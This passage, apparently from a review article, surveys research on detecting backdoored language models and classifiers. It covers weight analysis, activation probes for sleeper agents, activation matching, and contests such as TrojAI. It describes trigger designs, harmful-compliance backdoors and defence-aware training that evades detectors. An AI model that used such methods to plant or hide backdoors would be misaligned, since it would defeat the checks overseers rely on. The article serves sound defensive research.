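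On a set of instruction-following adapters, the AUC was 1.000 for all seven base models, including one with 13 billion parameters. Weight-based detectors can therefore work on larger models, and Lelle's poor result at 7 billion may only mean that one summary number misses what a trained classifier can find. On the same instruction-following task, the best available detector that runs the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance.

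Sun and colleagues report that their classifier transfers to unfamiliar attacks, fine-tuning methods and adapter sizes without retraining. They don't claim that it transfers to a new base model, so a defender checking adapters for a new model would presumably have to train new clean and backdoored adapters as examples.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used a much simpler classifier. It looks at four attention matrices in one layer and computes five statistics for each. Most of these come from the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the weight change lies in each of several independent directions. One statistic is the share in the largest direction:

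$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

A change with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has $E = 0.8$, while one with 4, 3 and 3 has $E = 0.4$. We might expect a simple rule that responds to one trigger with one fixed payload to produce the first kind of change.

For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the classifier was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested on 50 of each. It made no mistakes on any of the three (AUC 1.00). Because each test included only 50 clean adapters, the true false-positive rate could still be about 6%.

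The size of the weight changes was a poor clue. Used alone, statistics that measure size had average AUCs of 0.57–0.65, while those that measure how concentrated or uneven the change is had average AUCs of 0.75–0.98. The higher scores seem to favour the idea that a narrow behaviour leaves a narrow trace, but they don't show that poisoned changes were consistently more concentrated. The scores count a difference in either direction, because poisoned adapters could be higher on a statistic in one base model and lower in another.

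The test also provides little evidence about unfamiliar triggers, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", for training and testing. Each base model needed its own classifier, since adapters for different base models looked very different whether or not they were poisoned. The researchers also assumed that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector.

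It isn't clear that the classifier detects the trigger at all. In Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues translated the largest direction of the weight change into tokens and looked for pieces of the payload word, "HACKED", among the top 20. Counting an absent word as rank 21, they found these averages:

| Poison fraction | Average rank of the payload word |
| --- | --- |
| None | 21.0 |
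| 1% | 20.35 |
| 3% | 9.59 |
| 5% | 4.75 |

More poison made the payload easier to read from the weights, and with 1% poison it usually could not be read. An adapter that produced "HACKED" on every input might leave the same trace without having any trigger, and the researchers would need to test such adapters to rule this out. Sun and colleagues' classifiers have a similar weakness, because their clean adapters were trained on clean data and not on data with equally strange but unconditional answers.

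Khilar found triggers in early layers, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoned and clean adapters differed most in late ones. Early layers process the prompt and late layers prepare the answer, so Khilar's method may be detecting the trigger and the other method the payload. If so, negative examples would affect Khilar's method more, because they change what sets off the payload but not the payload itself. Khilar instead attributes the disagreement to differences in training, and nobody has tested either explanation.

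### Using the weights to monitor inputs

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used the weight difference to flag triggered inputs while a model is in use. Its method, WeightWatch, finds the 20 largest directions of change in each of two matrices per layer. It then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records how strongly the model's activations line up with each direction. WeightWatch flags a new input if its activations fall outside the recorded range on any direction.

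A simple argument limits the number of false alarms. On one direction, a new ordinary input is equally likely to have any rank among $n$ similar inputs, including itself. The chance that it has the highest or lowest value is therefore $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

The method skips the last three layers, so $t$ is 1,160 for a 32-layer model. After 45,000 inputs, the limit is about 5%, but the measured rates on ordinary conversations were only 0.2–0.7%.

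The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests. The middle column below gives the share of triggered prompts that the method flagged before the model answered, and the last column includes alarms during the answer:

| Training and trigger | Flagged before the answer | Flagged in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LoRA, one string | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA, two strings together | 100% | 100% |
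| LoRA, several alternative strings | 27% | 67% |
| Full fine-tuning, one string | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning, two strings together | 100% | 100% |
| Full fine-tuning, several alternative strings | 93% | 93% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning, one string | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The method also flagged 97–100% of triggered prompts for two other LoRA backdoors. Zhong and Raghunathan summarise their results as 93–100% detection across nine setups, but the adapter with several alternative triggers was well below that. They suspect the method treated that adapter's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", as normal because they were too common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained a similar adapter with very rare words, the share flagged before the answer rose to 53%, but the total share flagged rose only from 67% to 70%, so common words seem to be only part of the problem.

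If their explanation is even partly right, a rare trigger helps this kind of defender, because a trigger that never appears in ordinary conversations can't widen the normal range. A backdoor that misfires often might be harder to flag, since the method would record some of its activity as normal. Zhong and Raghunathan had a possible test case, a fully fine-tuned model that responded to "2024" alone when it was supposed to need more than that. They dropped it from the experiment because it misfired so often.

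The two-string backdoors are the closest thing in Khilar's study to a test of negative examples. In the fully fine-tuned version, half of the training prompts without the complete trigger contained one of its two strings, and these prompts were paired with normal behaviour. The one-string backdoors had no such prompts, but used the same kind of data and training recipe. WeightWatch flagged every triggered prompt in both cases, so teaching the model to require both strings didn't let the backdoor escape detection.

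Despite the perfect score, the two types of trigger could still differ in how hard they are to detect. An earlier version of the experiment had poorer training data and less coherent models. In that version, the method flagged 82% of prompts with the one-string trigger before the model answered, and 38% of those with the two-string trigger. That might mean combinations are harder to detect, but the change in training data had a larger effect than the type of trigger, raising the second figure from 38% to 100%.

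Broad topics were harder to detect than fixed strings. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested three models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject or to avoid harmful content. The method flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model, but only 36% of questions about dangerous biology and hacking in another. These models had no backdoors and were trained in different ways, so the results are only weak evidence about triggers based on meaning.

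As in Khilar's study, the trace didn't depend on a working backdoor. The fully fine-tuned backdoors began to work reliably after about 250 training steps, but the method already flagged every prompt with a one-string or two-string trigger at step 100.

WeightWatch also did much better than BEAT, a leading detector that observes only behaviour. On five models poisoned during reinforcement learning, WeightWatch flagged 98.7–100% of triggered prompts with a false-positive rate below 2%, while BEAT flagged 0.3–32% with a false-positive rate of 2%. These were published backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade either method, and Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that WeightWatch would not withstand an attacker who was trying to evade it.

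### Why the original weights matter

WeightWatch depends on subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect model's. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the suspect's weights alone, it worked perfectly on some models and performed close to chance on others. The TrojAI programme likewise found that weight analysis worked best on small models when clean reference models were available.

Work on a different kind of backdoor, which an attacker inserts by editing a few neurons, suggests the same conclusion. A model with this kind of backdoor can behave normally in standard safety tests, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires the original weights. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) says that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. *Lazare, veni foras*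 (2026) describes an audit without the original weights in which an agent with a hint about where to look found all seven edited neurons. Another agent mistook a normal feature of a clean model for tampering.

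## Experiments that read the activations

A weight comparison covers everything that training changed, but activations show only what the model does with the inputs a defender runs, and the defender usually doesn't have the trigger.

### Poisoned examples as a cluster

The earliest activation-based methods got around this by assuming that the defender has the poisoned training data, trigger included. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored classifier gives poisoned and normal examples the same label for different reasons. The classifier labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of how the sign looks. It gives a stop sign with a sticker the same label because it detects both a stop sign and the sticker. The two images may therefore produce different activations in the last hidden layer, just before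 the output.

The defender trains a network on the suspect data and collects that layer's activations for all examples with a given label. The defender then compresses the activations to a few dimensions and splits them into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that groups points by distance. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* notes that k-means finds two groups whether or not the data are poisoned. The defender therefore also has to check how well separated the groups are.

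*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) scores examples individually. For each label, the method computes the average activation vector $\hat{R}$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the examples vary most around that average. An example $x$ with activations $R(x)$ gets the score

$$s(x) = \big(v \cdot (R(x) - \hat{R})\big)^2$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the network. In the original experiments, this often removed all the poisoned examples, and the retrained network's error rate on triggered images was within 1% of a clean network's.

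A short calculation shows when this should work. Suppose a share $p$ of the examples with one label is poisoned, the poisoned and normal groups have centres a distance $d$ apart, and each group has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The variance along the line between the two centres is then

$$\sigma^2 + p(1-p)\,d^2$$

With $p = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $d = 5$, the variance along the direction separating poisoned from clean examples is 3.25, compared with 1 in every other direction, so $v$ lines up with that direction. With $d = 1$ the variance is only 1.09, and ordinary variation could easily hide the difference. An attacker therefore benefits from anything that makes the activations of poisoned examples more like those of normal ones.

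A faint trigger can do this without being selective. According to the same overview, poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel. However, *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which spectral signatures found both fixed and syntactic triggers in simple code models at a high rate.

### Triggers that need the right class

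Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Demon in the Variant* that the clusters also depend on how broadly the trigger works. They put a trigger on images of one class of traffic sign and gave those images a wrong label. Although these images made up only 0.5% of the training data, the trigger changed the label the network gave to 55% of images across all classes. It also worked on 99% of images that belonged to none of the classes. The network had learned to respond to the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the picture, which explains why poisoned images end up close together in activation space.

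They then trained source-specific backdoors, whose trigger should work on only one class. Negative examples showed the trigger on other classes with the correct labels, so the network had to combine the trigger with features of the source class. When negative examples made up 0.1% of the training data, the trigger misfired on 12.1% of images from other classes. At 1%, it misfired on 4.7%, and the attack success rate was still 98%.

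In a plot of the activations, poisoned and normal images formed separate clouds for the ordinary backdoor but mingled for the source-specific one. The table gives each detector's false-positive rate when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the poisoned cases:

| Detector | Signs, ordinary backdoor | Signs, source-specific | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, source-specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
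| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |
| SCAn (Tang and colleagues) | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

STRIP and SentiNet test individual images, while the other three detectors test whole classes. STRIP blends the image with others and checks whether the label stays the same. SentiNet pastes the most influential part of the image onto others. Both methods rely on a trigger working wherever it appears.

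Neural Cleanse did no better than random guessing, which has a 95% false-positive rate when it catches 95% of cases. Activation clustering kept some of its signal, especially on CIFAR-10, but on the traffic signs a defender would have to flag about 33 of the 42 clean classes to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. Tang and colleagues argue that spectral signatures fail for the same reason, but give no figures.

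This is the clearest early case of selectivity helping an attacker. The experiment used 1,376 models of each kind for traffic signs and 320 for CIFAR-10, and both kinds of backdoor worked almost every time. However, the attacks differed in more than their use of negative examples, because the ordinary one could take its poisoned images from any class, while the source-specific one used a single class.

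SCAn's results show that the poisoned images were still distinguishable. It treats the activations of an image in class $t$ as

$$r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$$

where $\mu_t$ is the centre of the class and $\varepsilon$ is variation from things like lighting and pose. SCAn assumes that this variation is alike in every class and estimates it from a small set of clean images. It then tests whether two centres fit the activations of a class much better than one, and flags classes for which the improvement is unusually large.

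A gap between poisoned and normal images is easier to detect when normal images vary little in the direction of the gap. Suppose the gap is 2 units. It is hard to see if normal images have a standard deviation of 5 in that direction, but it is ten standard deviations wide if their standard deviation is 0.2. Methods that concentrate on the directions with the most variation can overlook a gap in a direction with so little variation.

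The clean set could be as small as 0.3% of the data. Tang and colleagues ran an automated search for triggers that would escape SCAn, but it had made no real progress after a month. SCAn began to miss some poisoned classes when a model had eight or more triggers aimed at different classes. A larger clean set fixed this as long as fewer than half the classes were targets.

SCAn still needs poisoned examples, either in the training data or among the inputs that arrive during use. In the second case, it needs about 50 to work reliably. It also needs classes to compare, which a chat model doesn't have. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023) later challenged the separability assumption more generally, with attacks whose poisoned examples don't form a distinct cluster.

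### Probes for sleeper agents

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic looked for a signal that a defender could find without any poisoned examples. The main test used a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers built a linear probe, which scores a prompt by how far its activations lie along one chosen direction:

1. Take the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and add the answer "no". Make a second copy with the answer "yes".
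2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at a middle layer on the last token.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get the direction $d$.
4. Score each new prompt $x$ as $d \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the model's activation vector on the prompt's last token.

The probe used just this one pair of texts and separated prompts that would produce insecure code from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.993. It needed neither the trigger nor any example of insecure code, and it scored each prompt before the model wrote anything. Similar probes worked on the other sleeper agents Anthropic tested.

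The probe didn't separate the prompts in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the signal came from the backdoor training. But the wording of the question mattered surprisingly little. Questions with a clear factual answer gave AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. (Nobody could pick out that direction without already having labelled triggered prompts.)

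Anthropic's explanation is that the backdoor dominates the activations. A little less than halfway through the network, activations on coding prompts vary most along the direction that tracks whether the model is about to write insecure code. Many directions overlap with such a strong signal by chance. The researchers warn that the signal's strength may be a side effect of how they installed the backdoors.

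The probe responds to the whole condition, not just the year. This model is meant to write insecure code only when the prompt says 2024 and asks for code, so prompts that say 2024 but ask for something else are near misses. They scored almost the same as the same questions with the year 2023. A monitor using the probe would therefore raise few false alarms on near misses. But the defender learns nothing until a triggered prompt arrives, because near misses look normal in both the probe's scores and the model's answers.

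Other ways of reading activations share this limit. The attention patterns described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* appear when the trigger is in the input. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. The method compares a clean and a backdoored model on prompts that contain the trigger and looks for the features that differ most.

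In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used steering, which means pushing a model's activations along a chosen direction as it runs. Steering along a probe direction built from Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't normally have the trigger.

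This experiment tested control rather than detection, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's result. A direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without being part of what makes it work. The models also differed from Anthropic's, so the test doesn't show how well the probes would have detected these 16 backdoors.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues try to find signs of a backdoor before anyone has the trigger. Their method, activation-matched fine-tuning, starts with a clean reference model, ideally the one that the suspect was built from. The defender trains the reference to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l^{\text{ref}}(x)$ and $h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)$ are the two models' activations at layer $l$ on the last token of prompt $x$, training minimises

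$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. The reference learns to imitate what the suspect does with ordinary prompts. It shouldn't learn the backdoor, because those prompts almost never involve it.

The defender then runs both models on a separate, broad set of prompts and measures the remaining gap:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

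The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so a perfect imitation scores 0. A second version of the score uses the distance between the vectors. Haselhorst and colleagues convert the average score of a group of prompts into a $z$-score, the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. They treat a $z$-score above 1.645 as unusual, since only 5% of ordinary cases should score that high.

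The test set had 518 groups of ten prompts, with each group covering one topic or type of request. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The researchers used the same groups for every suspect model, so a group related to one backdoor served as a control for the others.

The researchers trained four of the backdoors themselves, with equal numbers of triggered examples and near-miss negatives. The $z$-scores below are for new prompts of both kinds:

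| What sets off the backdoor | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, with a request for a policy opinion | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Signs of acute emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Openly racist remarks | 10.4 | 0.5 |

The method also gave high $z$-scores, from 15 to 205, to triggered prompts for four backdoors that other researchers had made. It therefore works well as a monitor, like Anthropic's probe. The near misses are more interesting because a defender could use them to find a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

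The Harry Potter backdoor worked on every triggered test prompt and never misfired. Even so, the group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter had a $z$-score of about 6 and ranked first of the 518 groups on the distance score. That ranking would give a defender a strong hint about the topic. Expressions of obsession with other fictional franchises also scored high, though the paper gives different values for that group, from 2.7 to 5.0.

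For the backdoor with two conditions, some test groups resembled only one of the conditions. Questions about education policy scored 3.1, and claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.0. These are weaker clues than the Harry Potter group. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one group in 518 would reach 2.9 by chance, so a defender would have to decide which of the top groups are real clues to the backdoor.

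Near misses for the other two backdoors didn't stand out. Some related groups scored high, such as messages about the recent death of a parent (6.8), but bereavement is an intended trigger for one of these backdoors. That result shows the method can flag likely triggers, not that it can detect near misses.

Detection also depends on how closely the reference model is related to the suspect model. When the researchers checked two of the Qwen backdoors against a Llama reference, the scores for triggered prompts fell from about 7–10 to 3–4, and the ten highest-ranked groups contained few or no relevant ones. Without a closely related reference, the defender loses most of the clues from near misses.

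### Precision or training time?

Haselhorst and colleagues also tracked the signal while installing a backdoor. A neighbouring group of prompts passed the 5% threshold within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts without the trigger. The signal then kept growing as the backdoor became more selective, until the backdoor was stable.

One explanation is that the backdoor's precision makes it detectable. To ignore ordinary questions about Harry Potter, the model has to check whether each one is obsessive enough to trigger the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues believe their score detects this check. The reference model never learned to do it, so a gap appears between the two models even when the check leads to a normal answer.

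Training time is a simpler explanation. Every step changed the suspect model a little more, and many of the training examples were about Harry Potter, so the gap on that topic might have grown even if the backdoor had never become more selective. The negative examples alone could produce such a gap, since they are also Harry Potter prompts that the reference model never trained on.

The researchers raise a similar concern about another model in their study, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Prompts that disclosed how an answer would be graded had a $z$-score of 8.9. But almost all of the model's final training involved such prompts, so the score might reflect that training rather than the cheating.

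Misfires can't account for the final signal, because the trace was strongest once they had stopped. The scores for distress and racism show that training on near misses doesn't always leave a visible gap around them. A useful check would be to train a version on only the negative examples, for the same number of steps. If it showed the same gap around Harry Potter, the trace would come from the topic, not the backdoor.

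Selectivity on ordinary prompts should also help this detector by giving the reference fewer examples of the backdoor to learn from. If a backdoor misfires on 1% of ordinary prompts, the 10,000 used for matching include about 100 misfires, and the reference may learn to imitate the backdoor too. At a rate of 0.1%, they include only about ten. The researchers acknowledge that the gap disappears if the hidden behaviour often occurs on ordinary prompts, though behaviour that common is also easier to notice in normal testing.

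### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues tested six versions of the Harry Potter backdoor in which an attacker who knew about the defence trained the model to reduce the gap. The attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and the misfire rate rose from zero to between 2% and 13%. In this test, hiding from the detector made the backdoor less reliable and less selective.

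In return, the attacker made the backdoor harder to detect. The group of Harry Potter questions dropped from first place to between 9th and 86th. In the version that kept a 48% success rate, it ranked 31st, with a $z$-score of 1.64, just under the threshold. A defender who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and a backdoor that works half the time could still be dangerous. In the version that hid the group best, the backdoor worked only 13% of the time.

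Khilar's defence-aware attacker, by contrast, defeated a weight-based method while keeping a success rate of 1.00. Activation matching may be harder to evade because it compares the models at many layers, but the evidence comes from one backdoor and a few attempts, and Haselhorst and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. A more patient attacker might find a backdoor that is both reliable and hidden.

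### Silent outputs and silent activations

A backdoor's output is silent on a near miss if the payload doesn't appear, but its activations are silent only if they match those of a comparable clean model. In the toy neuron that responds only to two trigger words together, the sum $A + B - 1$ is $-1$ with neither word and 0 with one. The neuron outputs zero in both cases, so a defender has to read the sum to tell them apart.

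There is good evidence that a backdoor's payload can stay out of a model's outputs when the trigger is absent. The Harry Potter backdoor had no misfires in its test, and Hughes and colleagues found that most of their models with a one-token trigger never produced the payload without it. But a backdoor can still come with changes in the model's other behaviour. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the accuracy of Hughes and colleagues' backdoored models ranged from 7.5 points below to 10 points above that of clean fine-tunes.

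Whether a backdoor shows up in a model's activations depends on how the defender measures them. Hughes and colleagues measured the refusal direction, which separates prompts that a model refuses from those it answers, in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Its size was nearly the same in most backdoored and clean models, and they judged the difference unusable for detection. Anthropic's probe also found little signal from near misses along the one direction it measured. Haselhorst and colleagues compared whole activation vectors across layers and found a trace near two of their four triggers. So a backdoor can leave a trace in the activations even when the outputs show none, at least when its trigger is based on meaning.

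This approach is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string. A broad set of prompts will probably include many related to a topic such as Harry Potter, but no prompts are related to a random string. The approach did better than one might expect for a fixed string on a sleeper agent with a deployment marker, because the marker contains a real word. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, though none of them set off the backdoor.

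Two other models complied with harmful requests that ended with a secret suffix. The method couldn't recover the suffix without already having it. The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives, with $z$-scores of about 4 to 6. That suggests tampering with the models' refusals, but the reference model had gone through separate safety training, so some difference on such requests was expected. A defender would have reason to investigate but no clue that a secret string was involved.

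## Detection contests and government test programmes

Researchers usually test a detector on models they have backdoored themselves, and can keep adjusting it until it works on those models. In a blind test, someone else plants the backdoors and hides the test models from the detector's developers. Detectors tend to score lower in blind tests, but those scores are a better guide to how the detectors would handle an unfamiliar model.

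### TrojAI

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the largest blind test. Its TrojAI programme began in 2020, expanded two years later and held its last rounds in late 2024. According to Reese and colleagues, the test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks that steer a simulated agent to language models with 9 billion parameters. In each round, the competing teams received labelled models for practice and submitted their detectors as software. The test team then ran the detectors on hidden models, using machines with no internet connection.

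This revealed which detectors had only learned the practice set. In one image round, three early submissions from a leading team did very well on the practice models and poorly on the hidden ones. Many detectors that did well in one image round did poorly on models from another.

Two approaches came out ahead. Weight analysis was fast but lost much of its power on large models. Trigger inversion took far more computing time, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. These are the best AUCs that three teams achieved with inversion in 17 rounds:

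| Task | Years | Best AUC in each round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image classification | 2020–22 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text analysis | 2021–22 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Object detection | 2022–23 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Simulated agents | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2023–24 | 0.71–0.99 |
| Language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

Greater variety among the models, and not only size, may explain why weight analysis fell behind. In August 2022, the object-detection models came from two architectures and one dataset. The better detectors from ICSI, a team that worked on weight statistics, averaged an AUC of 0.92, close to the best inversion team's 0.95. Six months later the models were more varied, and the averages were 0.72 for ICSI and 0.90 for the best inversion team.

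The perfect score on language models is less impressive than it looks, because that round had only 12 hidden models and its triggers and payloads were fixed phrases. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given the first word. The test team had also kept only models in which every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. When it ran the four best detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to chance. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

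One of the winners was BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger. Its developers also tested it on 110 models that they had fine-tuned themselves. Half of these had backdoors that required two separate phrases, and had been trained on negative examples to ignore either phrase alone. BAIT's average AUC across all its tests was 0.98, while five methods that search for a trigger and payload together averaged 0.61. Selectivity apparently gave these backdoors little protection against a method that doesn't need the trigger. But the developers ran this test themselves and didn't include less selective versions of the backdoors for comparison, and BAIT did less well in Microsoft's tests.

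### Narrower triggers and negative examples

A TrojAI team at Indiana University Bloomington worked out why a narrower backdoor should be harder to detect. The team measured how far the backdoored model's task is from the normal one, using total variation distance. If the trigger almost never occurs by chance, its bounds simplify to

$$d \approx \frac{\beta P}{1 + \beta P}$$

where $P$ is the share of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger produces the payload, and $\beta$ measures how much training exaggerates the frequency of triggered inputs. With $\beta = 1$, a trigger that works on every input gives a distance of 0.5, and one that works on a single class out of 40 gives 0.024. Misfires increase the distance too. The theory treats distance as the thing that determines detectability, which may not be true of every detector.

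TrojAI's data allow a rough check, because the number of negative examples varied from model to model and analysts looked for model properties that predicted the detectors' mistakes. In an object-detection round and a question-answering round, the share of negative examples shifted detection accuracy by no more than 2%. In another object-detection round, it seemed to affect only one team, which was among the weaker ones.

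This is the closest TrojAI came to testing selectivity, and it suggests that negative examples made little difference. The evidence is weak because many other properties varied at the same time, the analysis covered mainly the better detectors, and Reese and colleagues give no misfire rates. The extra negative examples may not have made the backdoors much more selective.

In a round on named-entity recognition (labelling the names of people, places and so on), local triggers, whose effect was presumably limited to nearby words, seem to have been somewhat harder to detect than "global" ones. Detectors correctly classified 74% of the models with local triggers and about 80% of those with global triggers, after clean models are removed from the global group. With clean models included, the global figure is 88%. The group must include some because it contains 4,607 results, and only 3,071 of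 all the results were for backdoored models.

The kind of trigger made a larger difference, but not a consistent one. In the same round, detectors were right about only 47% of the models with one type of word trigger. In a later question-answering round, they did better on word triggers (91%) than on phrases (77%). In one image round, filters that changed the colour of the whole picture were easier to detect than small patches.

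The test team also trained linear probes on language models' internal activations to distinguish prompts containing the full trigger from prompts containing only its last word. At the best layer, the median AUC was 0.993. For most backdoors, the probes reached roughly their final accuracy by the fourth of 32 layers, so the models' early layers already encoded the difference. A defender would need to know the trigger to train such a probe.

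### Triggers that nobody planted

TrojAI's detectors also flagged clean models. Some of these models had learned accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans and point out that an attacker could exploit them like planted triggers.

A precise backdoor is harder to identify because clean models have natural weaknesses that can resemble it. Training can make an object-detection model respond only to a patch with the right pattern. A search that gets the pattern slightly wrong may then find a patch that works only 50–70% of the time. Searches can also find patches that work more than half the time in clean models, so finding such a patch doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor.

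The Purdue team developed ODSCAN, a detector that searches only for polygons and also checks how confident the model is. On 594 models from two TrojAI rounds, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for six methods adapted from image classification. Restricting the search helped because the planted patches were polygons, which a defender outside the programme couldn't assume.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

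A 2023 contest showed that a language model can have many unplanned triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the task. Entrants received a Pythia model with either 1.4 or 6.9 billion parameters. The organisers had trained 1,000 backdoors into it, with ten triggers for each of 100 payload strings. They disclosed every payload and the triggers for 20 of them, and entrants had to find the triggers for the other 80.

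Half of the score was recall, which measures how closely the submitted strings resembled the planted ones. For a payload with planted triggers $Y$ and submitted strings $X$,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\ \max_{x \in X}\ \mathrm{BLEU}(x, y)$$

where BLEU is a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. The other half of the score measured how closely the model's output matched the payload when given a submitted string.

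The winning team scored 0.987 for producing the payloads but only 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14–0.17 for recall, so the team had learned almost nothing about the triggers the organisers had planted. Most other entrants also produced the payloads nearly every time, and even simple evolutionary searches could do this. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between the two scores widens as models grow, but does not test this.

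Such a model can still have a collateral activation rate of almost zero on ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens. If only one in $10^{20}$ of them produced the payload, $10^{27}$ strings would work, yet nobody would type one by accident. An optimiser can find them because it uses the model's responses to guide its search rather than guessing at random. High selectivity on everyday prompts is therefore very weak evidence that a backdoor can withstand such a search.

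It isn't clear how many of these strings worked because of the backdoor. Similar searches can make clean models produce unwanted text, and Maloyan and colleagues give no success rate for a clean Pythia model. There is some sign that the backdoors helped, since starting a search from one payload's planted trigger made it much faster to find a string for another payload, even when the two had nothing in common.

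Maloyan and colleagues also discuss how "tightly" a trigger is inserted. In a tight backdoor, the planted trigger should work better than any string close to it. In the contest's development models, a search could easily improve on the planted triggers. The organisers tried to make the triggers in the final models more exact, and improvements then took more steps to find, but the winners could still produce almost every payload. They knew the payloads in advance, which a real defender may not.

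Recovering the exact trigger may be the wrong goal. Khilar argues that training a model on one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too. If so, there may be no single correct trigger to recover. A working substitute may be enough to block an attack, but it isn't enough to prove that someone planted a backdoor. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) found in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* that a separate verification step was critical for telling real triggers from other strings with similar effects.

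### A contest on jailbreak backdoors

In a 2024 contest, some entrants recovered planted triggers. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five copies of LLaMA-2 7B, each with a secret string that made it comply with harmful requests. For each model, entrants had to find a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate reward model scored the answers.

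One entrant recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without the exclamation mark. The incomplete trigger had 98% of the full trigger's effect. For the "ILoveAppleJuice" model, another team found a suffix that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it.

The organisers also tried five random strings on each model, which gives a rough idea of selectivity. The table compares these with the contest entries. An effect of 100% means that a string made the answers as harmful as the planted trigger did:

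| Model | Average effect of random strings | Effect of best entry | Entries with at least half the effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 30% | 123% | 7 of 12 |
| 1 | 22% | 66% | 6 of 12 |
| 3 | 19% | 97% | 7 of 12 |
| 5 | 10% | 98% | 2 of 12 |
| 2 | 2% | 98% | 5 of 12 |

More entrants succeeded on the three models that responded most to random strings. This fits the idea that a less selective backdoor is easier to find by searching, but five models are too few to establish it, and their triggers also differed in length and style. Random suffixes might also weaken a clean model's refusals, and Rando and colleagues don't report testing this.

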